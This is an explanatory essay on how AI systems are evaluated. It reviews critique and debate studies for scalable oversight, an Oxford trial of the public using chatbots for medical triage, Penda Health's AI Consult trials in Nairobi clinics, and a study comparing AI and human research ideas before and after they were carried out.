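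A written critique can point out faults without supplying the right answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues found that people given a model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people without them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues tested a model's critiques of code. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model alone and caught a similar number of real problems.

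Such critiques would have helped the lay people in Szymanski and colleagues' study if the critiques had mentioned the dangers of the ketogenic diet. But a lay person would still have to decide whether the warning was right, and internet access may not be enough for that. Even with web searches, outside experts answered only 34% of GPQA questions correctly, and guessing would have given 25%.

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The idea is that a mistake should be easier to recognise once an opponent has pointed it out. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. When judges saw only the question and two possible answers, humans were right 60% of the time and language models 48%. After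 reading a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and models 76%.

So debate helped judges who could not look up the source. They still saw parts of it, because debaters could quote the story. A program marked which quotations were genuine, so a debater could not win with an invented passage. In an earlier experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people a single round of written arguments with extracts from the text, which did not improve their accuracy.

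Judges seem to answer more accurately when they hear two opposing advisers instead of one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues compared debates between people with advice from one person who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing the single adviser. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, logic and other subjects, using models as both debaters and judges. Debate again beat a single adviser, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge.

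All these questions had stored answers, and the stories contained passages that a debater could quote. Medical debaters could sometimes quote a guideline or a drug's licence. But there may be no passage to quote in support of a maintainer's sense that a change does not belong in the project. An outside judge would then, like Goldman's novice, have to choose between two fluent speakers without a way to check their premises. Researchers could test how much debate helps in such cases by having two models argue over patches that maintainers have already accepted or rejected, and asking programmers from other projects to predict each decision.

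## Studies that follow the work to its outcome

Researchers who validate a grader against practitioners' verdicts can't discover a mistake that the practitioners share. They can discover one by following the work to its outcome, as Pierre Louis did when he compared patients bled early with patients bled late. Suppose the doctors in the earlier example prefer long, thorough discharge letters, but patients return to hospital less often when the family doctor receives a short one. A grader that matched the hospital's doctors perfectly would reward the worse letters, and researchers would discover this only by checking readmissions.

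### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed where the right course of action fell on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

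The Oxford-led team then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that informed the choice. The team collected 600 responses per group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

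| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%.

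The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Participants then left many of those correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' lists were hardly more accurate, at 38.7%, so they had little success in picking out the correct suggestions.

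The scoring may explain part of the gap between models and participants in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and a model answering alone may have listed more conditions than participants, who named only 1.33 on average. The gap was much smaller for the choice of action, which had a single right answer.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) reports that one participant described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised going to hospital. Another described the same symptoms with a "terrible" headache, and the model advised lying down in a dark room.

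### Whether cheaper tests predicted the results

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark could have predicted the participants' results. They selected 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions and found that the models' scores on them were largely uncorrelated with the results of the participants who used those models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

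They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient without medical knowledge, consulted one of the three models and answered the same questions. These simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

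When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real GPT-4o users did only about 3 points better at choosing an action. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' results did not predict the real users' results. These estimates are imprecise because each is based on ten scenarios, and some scenarios had very few matching exam questions (six for tinnitus). But a company that relied on either the simulation or the exam questions would have expected its users to do much better than they did.

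The trial's participants were not ill. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, says people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone in pain might describe the symptoms better, or might panic and leave more out. The trial followed the advice only as far as the user's decision, which it measured against doctors' answers, so it could not have shown that the doctors were wrong.

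### Newer models

The participants used the models between August and October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson, citing internal data, told CNA that the company had since phased out the version tested and that current models answer health questions significantly better. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's authors replies that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

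Those studies also have problems. A study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, reported that it recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the testers made the model pick one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in exam form and as messages that a patient might write. The messages are closer to ordinary use, but a researcher who writes them also decides what the patient mentions, and what patients mentioned was one of the main problems in the Oxford study.

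*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study that Google's parent company funded at one hospital. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, but in up to six conversations they put something right or supplied something missing. Without a group of similar patients who did not use the chatbot, the study cannot show whether it left anyone better off.

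No one seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with 2026 models, so its results are weak evidence of how much a current chatbot would help, though they are still good evidence that exam scores can mislead. A newer model that asked better questions might recover much of the information that participants left out. The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages.

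### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda and OpenAI studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before going on, though the officer still makes every decision.

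*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing that the study was about an AI tool or which officers had it. A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The approximate error rates in the table follow from the reductions the study reports.

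| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction, rated by physicians | Relative reduction, rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 21.5% |

The last column shows how a grader can pass validation and still exaggerate an improvement. Agreement among the physicians was low (a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29), and GPT-4.1 agreed with individual physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another. But its ratings showed a much larger reduction in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because the officers had been responding to one language model's criticism of their notes, and another language model was grading the result.

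The physicians' ratings may also overstate the benefit, because the physicians too saw only the notes. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters compared with 490 for officers without it. If an officer had always asked about allergies but now wrote down the answer, the recorded error would disappear without any change in the patient's care.

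### Fewer errors, but no clear change in patients

Penda called patients eight days after their visit, but about 60% did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Patients in the two groups were also about equally likely to return unexpectedly or go to another clinic.

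The physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of the visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better a week later. Many common illnesses go away whatever the treatment, so most errors may have had no visible effect by then. That makes it very hard to detect a benefit from preventing them. The tool prevented a treatment error in about 7.2% of visits. Suppose one such error in 20 leaves someone unwell who would otherwise have recovered. The tool would then reduce the share of unwell patients by

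7.2% × 1/20 = 0.36 percentage points

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, a study would need follow-up answers from about 48,000 patients in each group, more than the total number of visits in this one. So the calls do not show that the prevented errors were harmless or that patients benefited.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a follow-up trial designed mainly to test patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

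Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without it. Neither result was statistically significant, and the adjusted estimate is consistent with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, though their interval includes reductions large enough to matter to a clinic.

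Experts again preferred the notes of officers with the tool, and the odds that they considered the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher for those officers. But the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure, though those estimates were also imprecise. As in Oxford, decisions did not reflect all of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. The experts thought 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

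A 14-day measure can also miss a success. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited the tool with helping her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. If Njeri had sent the child home, the harm might have come months later, after the 14-day window had closed.

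### Which outcome to count

Another result from the first Nairobi study shows why outcomes should not automatically take precedence over practitioners' judgement. Patients who had received medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that patients who wanted medicine and got it felt that the clinic had looked after them, rather than that the physicians were wrong about good treatment. A tool trained to reduce visits to other clinics might therefore learn to recommend unnecessary antibiotics. Some of the harm would fall on other people, because overuse helps bacteria become resistant, and follow-up calls to patients would not detect it.

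Someone has to use medical knowledge to decide which outcomes count and how long to wait for them. Death and hospital admission are the least disputed measures, but they are rare in primary care. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between measures that are easier to attribute to the model and measures, such as the death rate, that matter more but have many other causes. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, suggests that future trials may need to combine several outcomes or measure the care itself. Measuring the care means judging it by practitioners' standards, which the outcomes were supposed to test.

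A health system could break this circle for some standards with one very large study. It could link each kind of error in the notes to patients' outcomes, adjust for how ill the patients were, and find out which errors predict harm. Later studies could then count those errors and ignore the ones that affect only the notes.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Researchers often judge proposals before the work is done, for example when they award grants. In one study, experts in natural language processing rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them, and judged the AI's ideas significantly more novel. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) later tested those ratings by having people carry out the ideas.

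They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers rated the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 10.

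| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI's ideas started ahead of the human ideas on all four ratings and finished behind. Their ratings fell significantly more on every measure. It is less certain that they ended up worse, because the final differences were not significant when each idea counted once. Across the ideas, ratings before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. The AI ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to end up less exciting.

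The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the work, they often assumed a method would succeed. One wrote that an idea would deserve publication "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards they could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison. Some of the studies the AI proposed were also too expensive. For six of its ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation with automatic scoring, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

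Poor execution is a less likely explanation. People working on the AI's ideas spent fewer hours on average (94 compared with 113), but reviewers rated both groups' code the same and judged both about equally faithful to the original idea. The ideas were all about prompting language models, so the result may not apply to biology or to research that takes years. A newer model might also propose better ideas.

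Practitioners gave the first set of ratings, so an automated grader that reproduced them perfectly would also have favoured the AI's ideas and had little ability to predict the quality of the finished work. The second ratings are better evidence because the reviewers could see results, but they are still opinions. A stricter test would be whether other researchers can use the methods and get the same results.

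### What outcomes cannot settle

Carrying out 43 small projects took researchers almost 4,400 hours. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the work and reviews cost about $123,000, excluding computing. The Oxford trial cost less per person, but its results appeared 16 months after the last participant finished, when the models were already out of date. A company that releases a new model every few months cannot wait for a trial of each one, so it will need faster, cheaper tests that earlier trials have shown to predict outcomes.

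An outcome depends on the users as well as the system. During the first month in Nairobi, officers with AI Consult made only 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then fixed delays in the software, had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved. In the following weeks, with the same model, GPT-4o, the reduction was 12.7%. A clinic that installed the same tool without the coaching might see little benefit, and its results would reflect its management as much as the model.

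Researchers running a trial of moral advice would first have to choose what to measure. Suppose they randomly gave an AI adviser to half of a group of people who were deciding whether to report a colleague's drinking. A year later, they could count accidents at work, lost jobs, broken friendships or regrets. Someone who thinks preventing harm matters most would look at the accidents, while someone who thinks the person asking owed the colleague a private conversation first would say that none of these outcomes settles whether the advice was right. Lay people's ratings of the advice wouldn't settle it either, because people can be grateful for bad advice.

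Practical uses of pure research can also take a long time to appear. In 1640 Pierre de Fermat stated a theorem about the remainders after division by a prime number. In 1977 three computer scientists used a generalisation of it in RSA, an encryption method that later became widely used on the internet. A study of practical outcomes would have had to run for more than 300 years to find this use. Mathematicians had valued the theorem long before then, for reasons unrelated to encryption.
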